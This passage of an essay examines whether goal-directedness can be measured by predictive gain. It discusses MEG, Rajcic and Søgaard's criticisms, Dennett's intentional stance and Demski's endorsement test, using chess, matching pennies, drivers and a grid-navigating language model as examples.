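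The long wait also depended on the conditions in the flasks. Taylor's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* reports that other scientists got *E. coli* to use citrate sooner by changing some of these conditions, and describes a dispute over how to interpret this result. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) also questions the usual account, but agrees that no second population in Lenski's experiment has gained the ability to use citrate.

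The bacteria only partly match the ten drivers, because the twelve results were not equally good. Eleven populations did not evolve the ability to use the citrate, a large supply of food. Natural selection favours mutations that help now, whether or not they lead towards using citrate, so some of the unpredictability comes from weak optimisation.

Lenski's genetic data fit the rule about grouping more closely. In the populations with normal mutation rates, more than half of the mutations that altered a protein were in 2% of the protein-coding genes. If those genes are of average size, an observer who knows which they are can put the chance of such a mutation falling in them at 50% instead of 2%, a gain of about 1.8 bits. The exact mutation is still very hard to predict, since two populations very rarely had the same one. The observer also has to sequence bacteria to identify those genes,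 because knowing that selection favours fast growth isn't enough.

### When every outcome is equally good

At the extreme, the target set contains every possible outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard use two such cases to criticise MEG, which scores a goal-based forecast against chance. In "No Cheese", a mouse that may be looking for cheese is in a grid that has none, so wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. In "Black Hole Collector", a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so wandering at random always succeeds.

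Rajcic and Søgaard argue that, without some qualification, the definition behind MEG makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. MacDermott and colleagues can reply with their proof that a system scores zero for such goals, which applies when no decision has a causal path to anything the utility depends on. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move. They are less sure about the black hole, because the mouse's choices lead to different, though equally good, states.

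The definition of MEG also gives zero when every policy has the same expected utility. There is then only one level of success to model, and the most random policy at that level gives each of the n options a probability of 1/n, the same as the chance forecast. Each term in the sum is therefore log(1/n) − log(1/n) = 0. Predictive gain is zero too when the target set contains all N outcomes, because log₂(N/N) = 0 bits.

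Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest score available in the empty grid, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed towards cheese. They are right, but the behaviours are equal because the goal predicts none of them. The objection does show that a score of zero is weak evidence about what the mouse wants. A hungry mouse that searched the empty grid row by row and a mouse with no interest in cheese would both score zero for getting cheese. Putting some cheese in the grid would help tell them apart.

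Rajcic and Søgaard also mention a method by Everitt and colleagues that first uses controlled tests to measure what a system can do, then compares its behaviour with the best it could manage given those abilities. This could distinguish a lack of interest from a lack of ability.

### How finely to describe a goal

Even when a goal rules out some outcomes, an observer has to decide how precisely to specify the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to distinguish a system directed towards a state that meets n conditions from one directed towards a state that meets those and one more. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under a certain number of minutes. If the goal is to obtain cheese, it may be unclear whether legally owning it would count.

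Suppose all ten drivers use the left. Their goal might be to avoid collisions, or to avoid collisions and drive on the left. The second goal predicts the assignment 1 bit better, but specifying "left" instead of "right" takes 1 bit, so neither description is better for a single day. Over a month, the second goal does better than the first alone, but so does the first goal combined with a habit of using the same side as the day before. Moving the drivers to France would distinguish the two goals, because drivers who only want to avoid collisions would switch to the right.

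MEG can include the extra bit in the simpler goal's score. If the ten drivers choose simultaneously, two models achieve full success, "all left" and "all right". The formula uses whichever fits the behaviour better, so the score is 10 bits. If the drivers choose one at a time and see the earlier choices, the most random successful policy has the first driver toss a coin and the others copy that driver's choice, so the score is 9 bits.

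An insurer who only wants to know whether the drivers will crash doesn't need to choose between the two descriptions while everyone drives on the left, because both predict no collisions. The choice matters when predicting what the drivers will do in France. Observing them there can distinguish these two descriptions, but Rajcic and Søgaard are right that there is no general way to settle on one. Someone can always add a condition that no test has covered, for example that a mouse wants cheese only in this grid.

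## What the failures mean for attributing goals

Suppose a chess player who badly wants to win plays an opponent of exactly equal strength. Leaving draws aside, an observer who knows what she wants can still only give her even odds. Under the prediction-cost criterion, a system has a goal when attributing the goal to it lets an observer make better predictions, or make them with less effort. Knowing what this player wants doesn't help to predict the result, so the criterion seems to imply that she doesn't want to win, even though she plainly does.

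One reply is to predict her moves instead of the result. Dennett (1991) estimates, in a footnote to *Real Patterns*, that treating a chess opponent as a rational agent usually rules out ninety per cent of the legal moves. If all the legal moves are equally likely under the baseline, and the remaining tenth are equally likely under the forecast, the forecast gains log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits, per move, and about 130 bits over 40 moves. The observer can therefore predict something about her moves while predicting nothing about the result. This is the reverse of the airport example, where the passenger could predict the destination but not the turns.

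MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the system scores at least as high for the best-fitting goal about the nearer outcome as for the best-fitting goal about the distant one. This supports looking for goals closer to the decisions. The chess player affects the result of a game only through the positions she leaves on the board, so an observer who finds no sign of a goal in the results can look for one in the positions.

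The choice of baseline matters too, because even odds are right only if she is trying. If she didn't care about the result, she might win 5% of her games against an equally skilled opponent who did. Compared with that baseline, learning that she wants to win improves the prediction by about 1.2 bits per game.

Neither reply helps with matching pennies. One player may choose his moves by tossing a fair coin because he wants to win, and another because he is bored. Both are equally likely to play heads or tails, and to win or lose, whatever their opponents do, so knowing which player wants to win doesn't improve any forecast about the game.

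One could keep a link between goals and prediction by accepting that goals are relative to an observer and a setting. One could also treat predictive savings as evidence of a goal rather than as what having a goal consists in, or score the attribution over a range of opponents, environments and questions.

### Goals relative to an observer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) argued that whether something counts as an intentional system depends on who is predicting it and how. A chess computer's opponent can treat it as wanting to win, while someone redesigning it predicts it from its program and a repairman predicts it from its physical state. These ways of predicting it don't contradict one another. Dennett also recognised that the opponent's predictions could fail because the opponent doesn't know the computer's goals or what information it has, because there is no single best move,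 or because the opponent is too weak a player to find the best move.

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take a similar view of agency in general. They argue that measuring a system's agency requires a reference frame, which is a set of four choices: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to treat as causes, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. An observer has to choose which goals are meaningful because some goal can be found for anything that produces outputs. A rock, for example, could be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power could be a principle for choosing a frame, but they leave open which principles are defensible. Their argument is philosophical, and they have not yet defined a frame mathematically.

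*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also treats the intentional stance as optional and suggests there will usually be many ways to interpret one system as an agent. It questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents by checking if their behaviour is optimal for some task.

If goals are relative in this way, the chess player stops wanting to win when she faces an equal and starts again when a beginner takes the equal's place, although nothing about her has changed. A relativist can reply that a parked car doesn't change either when a passing cyclist describes it as moving backwards. But people also use goals to explain things. If someone asks why she studied openings for six months before she knew whom she would play, "because she wants to win" seems to be the right answer whoever her opponent is. The relativist can agree, since knowing her goal would have helped to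 predict the studying, but only by switching to a new question when the goal doesn't help to answer the old one.

Goals can depend on an observer's judgement without varying from one observer to another. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne discusses Dennett's later claim that being a believer is just being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. Byrne takes this to mean that the facts about what someone believes and wants match the conclusions of an ideal interpreter. As Byrne describes her, Dennett's ideal interpreter uses the same methods as ordinary people but has unlimited concentration and is never wrong about the physical facts. On this view, an observer who disagreed with her about what someone wants would be mistaken.

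An interpreter with unlimited concentration has little need to save effort. After watching the chess player spend twenty minutes on a move, such an interpreter would presumably still conclude that she wants to win, whoever her opponent is. The conclusion would come from the ordinary practice of interpreting people and would no longer depend on saving effort.

### Savings as evidence of a goal

A system might have a goal even when attributing that goal to it does not make its behaviour easier to predict. Easier prediction would then be evidence of a goal in the way that a fever is evidence of an infection, which a patient can also have without a fever.

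On this view, an observer can infer the chess player's goal from her results even though nobody can predict them. Suppose again that she wins half her games against equals if she is trying and 5% if she isn't. A win multiplies the odds that she is trying by 10, and a loss roughly halves them. After five wins and five losses, the odds have risen by a factor of about 4,000. An observer who gave even odds on every game can therefore end up almost certain that she is trying to win.

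MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG, which scores how much better a system's decisions can be predicted from a goal than by chance, as a measure of evidence. In one experiment, they calculated optimal policies for crossing a grid to reach a target region, which they varied from one to four squares long. The score for the true goal fell as the region grew, although every policy was optimal. More policies do well when the target is large, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed higher because the policies headed for the nearest target squares, which also fitted a narrower goal. MacDermott and colleagues add that a low score may only mean that nobody measured what the system was aiming at.

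Anyone who treats savings as evidence has to explain what a goal is apart from the savings. Dennett's *Real Patterns* contains a test case. One program prints six frames of 900 dots each, drawing five black bars in each frame and adding random noise. If the noise makes a quarter of the dots wrong, a description that names the bars and then specifies the errors can be up to about 170 bits shorter than a list of every dot. In the last frame, the noise is so heavy that naming the bars saves nothing.

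Dennett thinks "indiscernible pattern" is close to a contradiction. For him, data contain a pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing them in full, even if nobody has found the shorter description. By that standard, there are no bars in the last frame, and there is no pattern in the coin tosses of someone who wants to win at matching pennies. A critic can reply that the program did print the bars, and that the player did toss the coins because they wanted to win.

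The critic might locate the goal inside the system. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for beliefs and desires in a system's internal representations and its dispositions to act. The chess player could have both, whoever her opponent is. In an example that Byrne discusses, Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body without a brain. A computer on Mars controls the body using a vast list of what a typical human would do after any history and any stimulus. An observer could predict the body's behaviour by treating it as a person. Peacocke denies that it has beliefs or desires, whereas Byrne thinks this is debatable. If Peacocke is right, a large gain in predictability from attributing beliefs and desires to a system can be misleading evidence that it has them.

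The recent paper *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for goals inside a language model that moves one step at a time through a text grid towards a goal square. The researchers trained separate programs to read the model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, as well as plans several steps long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map.

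Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that very different internals can produce the same goal, so there may be no common sign to look for.

The two results don't conflict, because one concerns a single model's activity as it runs and the other concerns the weights of many networks. Finding the goal square on an internal map doesn't prove that the model is trying to reach it, because a system can represent a place without having the goal of reaching it. Rajcic and Søgaard raise a further difficulty, that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese without representing cheese.

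### Scoring a goal over many settings

The chess player's wish to win would be obvious to an observer who saw her play a range of opponents. If G(e) is the predictive gain in a setting e, and w(e) is the weight that the observer gives to that setting, the average gain is

S = Σ w(e) · G(e),

where the weights add up to 1. A setting here includes the opponent, the environment and the question. Suppose she has a 99% chance of beating a beginner and a 50% chance of beating an equal. The gains over a coin toss are then about 0.92 bits and zero, so if both opponents have the same weight, the average is 0.46 bits. This figure doesn't change when the organisers decide whom she will play tonight.

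Changing the opponent also distinguishes a matching pennies player who wants to win from a bored one, since only the first has a reason to exploit an opponent's bias towards heads. *The ground of optimization* defines optimisation over a similar range of conditions, with many starting points and disturbances.

Attributing a goal can have an advantage over a mechanical rule only if different settings demand different behaviour. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, replaces a thermostat's goal of keeping a room close to 68 degrees with the rule that a switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. The rule works just as well on every winter's day, so testing the thermostat on more winter days will not give the goal an advantage. No comparably short rule covers everything a strong chess player does to beat different opponents.

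Someone still has to choose the settings and their weights. If the organisers always pair the chess player with equals, and the observer counts only games that take place, the average gain is zero. Including beginners as opponents means counting games she will never play. Requiring a gain in only one setting would attribute goals too readily. A heater stuck on might keep a room at exactly 20 °C on one mild day, and someone who saw only that day could conclude that this was its goal.

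Current tests leave the evaluator to choose how to disturb the system. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure AI agents, describes Chiappetta and Mahari's Functional Intentionality Test, which scores how well a system keeps its goal. A system that can restate its goal but is easy to redirect gets 1 point, one that keeps the goal over a short period gets 2, and one that keeps it despite distractions or moderate disturbances gets 3. The score therefore depends on which distractions and disturbances the evaluator uses.

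In the experiments with a language model in a grid, the researchers rotated and reflected the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance, so the goal of reaching the target square predicted its behaviour equally well across them. The researchers then added a key and a locked door that made the key necessary, and the model collected the key and reached the target every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key on 17% of its runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. An evaluator who tried only rotations would have missed this attraction to the key.

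There are at least three principled ways to choose the range, but each has a cost:

- An observer could use the settings in which people will actually rely on the system. A passenger cares about drives to the airport, for example. But the system's goals would then change whenever someone found a new use for it.
- The range could consist of the settings that shaped the system. Dennett suggests this in his 1971 discussion of imaginary creatures on a distant planet. If natural selection has shaped them, an observer can expect them to respond suitably to at least the more common events around them. This gives no assurance about events unlike any in their past.
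- The range could include every environment that a computer can simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones, as in Vanessa Kosoy's default prior. But which environments count as simple depends partly on the reference machine.

A wide range is also hard to test. MacDermott and colleagues note that records of past behaviour are not enough to calculate MEG, because the observer must also be able to run different policies in the environment.

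### Would the observer copy the choice?

Abram Demski, who introduced the idea of Vingean agency, proposed a test in December 2023 that doesn't use predictive gain. He was dissatisfied with the baseline in Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power. In the airport example, the passenger gives each turn about the same probability but still expects the car to reach the airport, because they believe that the friend is heading there. The baseline is supposed to be a friend who turns at random, and the passenger's beliefs don't include such a friend.

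To construct the baseline, the passenger has to forget that the friend is an agent while keeping every other belief about the city. Demski doubts that there is a general method for doing this. Any method would probably have to detect the agent to determine what to remove, and detecting agents was the original problem. He therefore regards Yudkowsky's measure as a check on agents that someone has already found. One commenter replied that people do this sort of thing all the time. He judges a friend's competence, for example, by imagining what a typical person would have done in the friend's place. Demski agreed that people can do it but doubted that anyone could turn it into satisfactory mathematics.

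His alternative is to ask whether the observer would adopt the system's choice. In the simplest case, two people think that a coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, and then one of them looks at it. The other will now accept whatever the first believes about the coin, without having to consider the first person infallible. Demski calls this endorsement, and "control endorsement" is the version for actions. If U is the system's supposed goal and A is the set of available actions, an observer control-endorses the system when, for every action a in A,

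C(U, A | the system chose a) = a.

C is the observer's possibly imperfect way of choosing actions. The expression on the left is the action the observer would pick in pursuit of U after learning that the system picked a. If that action is always a, the observer sees the system as an agent pursuing U.

This test distinguishes Deep Blue from RandomBlue, an imaginary player that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities the observer assigned to Deep Blue's moves. An observer who wanted to win would copy a surprising move by Deep Blue but ignore the same move by RandomBlue.

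The test still works when opponents are evenly matched. An observer who is weaker than both chess players would copy White's moves if playing White and Black's moves if playing Black, however uncertain the result. But the test can't be applied when the goal is unknown, because someone has to supply the goal, U. The test also needs limits on what U can be. Otherwise, a falling rock could be assigned the goal "do whatever this rock does", and an observer with that goal would copy the rock every time.

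Whether a weak optimiser's choice is useful to an observer depends on what the observer knows. The flat-hunter has a 5% chance of choosing the best of 1,024 flats. An observer who knows nothing about the flats should still copy him, because the flat he picks is about 55 times as likely to be the best as any other particular flat. An observer who can rank the flats would ignore him and choose the best one.

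The formula also doesn't specify what should happen when options tie. In matching pennies, for example, learning that a player tossed a coin and got heads gives the observer no reason to prefer either side. One could add a rule that the observer copies the system unless something else is better. The ten drivers would then pass, since no assignment is safer than everyone using the left. But so would a mouse that falls into Rajcic and Søgaard's black hole whichever way it goes, because all its choices are equally good.

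### Children and other less capable agents

The same commenter objected that children are clearly agents, even though he does everything more competently than they do. Another asked whether a strong chess player would have to deny that a weaker player was an agent.

Suppose a child picks the right one of two puzzle pieces 70% of the time, an adult does so 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the adult is right about 63% of the time, so the adult won't copy the child. By the test, the adult doesn't see the child as an agent trying to solve the puzzle.

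Demski replied that children surprise him often enough while pursuing their own goals to pass the test in many cases. For the other cases, he proposed judging children from the perspective of someone with less time, memory or information. An adult who had only a moment to look at the puzzle might choose correctly 60% of the time. When the two disagreed, the child would be right about 61% of the time, so this adult would copy the child.

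A third commenter pointed out that the list of available actions matters too. An adult may be better than a child at picking up an object, but would probably do worse than the child if the adult had to choose the angle of every joint or the timing of every nerve signal.

Demski's reply still lets us attribute goals to children, but an observer with little enough information would copy almost anything that does better than chance. Someone who can't feel the temperature of a room would copy the thermostat. Whether we attribute goals to a system then depends on which limited perspectives we allow, much as an average gain depends on which settings we include.

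Demski also wanted the test to show degrees of trust. An observer trusts one adviser more than another if the observer would still copy the first after hearing the second, but would not copy the second after hearing the first. Demski expected this ranking to be transitive, meaning that if Ben ranks above Ann and Ann above Cat, then Ben ranks above Cat. A commenter found a counterexample in which the observer has to guess how a hidden coin landed. Ann guesses correctly 75% of the time and Ben 99%. Cat calls heads whenever Ben is wrong and tails whenever he is right.

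An observer who hears Ann and Cat copies Ann, because Cat's call alone carries no information about the coin. An observer who hears Ben and Ann copies Ben, who is right in about 97% of their disagreements. But an observer who hears Ben and Cat does the opposite of what Ben recommends whenever Cat calls heads. So Ben ranks above Ann and Ann ranks above Cat, but Ben doesn't rank above Cat.

The commenter suspected that such cases will arise whenever one adviser's choices can carry information about another's. Demski wondered whether a different measure of relative trust could avoid them. The counterexample means these comparisons can't always rank systems by competence, but it doesn't affect the yes-or-no test for a single system.

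### Whether a relative measure can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from their criticisms that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property the system has by itself. They also see a tension in measures that draw on Dennett. If attributing a goal is justified by its usefulness in prediction, then several attributions can be equally valid, each useful in its own context. Treating the score as a measure of the system's true goal brings back the inner essence that Dennett's approach was meant to do without.

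One can accept most of this and still think that the measures are exact. jbkjr argues that there is an objective fact about how well the intentional stance models a system from a given observer's point of view. The mouse's MEG score, for example, depends on the options, surroundings and goal that someone specifies, just as a car's speed depends on the frame of reference. Once these are specified, with getting cheese as the goal, anyone who does the calculation correctly will get the same score.

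The comparison with speed is imperfect because physics has rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues offer no such rules for agency. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. If the goal can be about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score. An observer who knows a mouse's score for getting cheese can't infer its score for avoiding cats. The reply therefore shows that a relative score can be a fact, but not that one of the many possible scores is the right one.

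Rajcic and Søgaard do not want researchers to abandon measurement, and they are open to treating these measures as useful tools if people state the assumptions and use the tools only in suitable settings. They would prefer to watch how behaviour develops in realistic simulations with many agents, where an observer can study features such as persistence without attributing mental states. They acknowledge that a simulation may soon be out of date because the ways people use AI systems keep changing. Someone also has to decide what goes into the simulation, which is again the problem of choosing a range.

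### Comparing the failures

The table applies three tests to the main failures. "Outcome savings" is how much knowing the goal helps predict the result. "Action fit" is how much better than chance the goal predicts the system's choices, as in MEG. "Endorsement" is Demski's test.

| Case | Outcome savings | Action fit | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched chess players | None over a coin toss, because their skills cancel out | Good, because the goal rules out most legal moves | Yes, if the observer is weaker than both |
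| Optimal play in matching pennies | None, because a fair coin wins half the time | None, because no model can predict a fair coin | Undecided, because heads and tails are equally good |
| A driver with an unknown destination | None, because all 1,024 places remain equally likely | Perfect, but only in hindsight, because some destination fits any single trip | Impossible to test until someone supplies the destination |
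| A satisficer who accepts 512 of 1,024 flats | 1 bit, because half the flats qualify | 1 bit, because the choice is the outcome | No, if the goal is the best flat and the observer knows of a better one |
| A flat-hunter who finds the best flat 5% of the time | 0.2 bits, because the other flats take most of the probability | 0.2 bits, for the same reason | Yes, if the observer can't rank the flats, and otherwise no |
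| Ten drivers avoiding collisions | 9 bits about collisions but none about which side they use | 9 or 10 bits, because only two assignments are safe | Yes, if the observer copies when options tie |

One can test whether a failure is due to the observer's ignorance by supplying the missing fact and checking whether the savings appear. An observer who learns the strange driver's destination gains 10 bits. In the medical example, an observer who knew which treatment the system believed to be better could predict its choice. These cases show only that the observer was uninformed, so they count against the criterion only if a goal must be useful even to people who don't know what it is.

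The observer of the evenly matched chess players knows what both want and how good they are, but still can't predict the winner with better than even odds. This counts against any criterion for attributing goals that requires knowledge of the goal to improve predictions of a single game's result. Matching pennies also counts against a criterion based on predicting the actions in a single game. Both criteria may survive if they are applied across a range of opponents.

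The observer of the ten drivers knows their goal fully and can predict from it that they won't crash, but not which side they will use. A criterion for attributing goals therefore has to state which question it is about.

Weak optimisers are harder to classify. A low score seems fair for a flat-hunter who chooses almost at random but unfair to a child who is trying as hard as possible, because the score doesn't distinguish a lack of effort from a lack of ability. The same problem arises with the language model in the grid, whose moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and gained more walls. That could easily happen without any change in what it was trying to do. Requiring endorsement by a capable adult fails the child for a worse reason, since the result would change if the adult became less capable.

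Sometimes attributing a goal to a system doesn't help us predict what it will do, because another method already works well. For the Monday taxi, that method is to consult the record of its past trips. Testing a range of settings shows what the goal adds in this case, because the record fails when the flight moves to the other airport. Such testing doesn't help with the satisficing flat-hunter, who takes the first acceptable flat on a list. An observer who has the list and knows his standard can predict his choice by simulating his search, and this works just as well on any other list.
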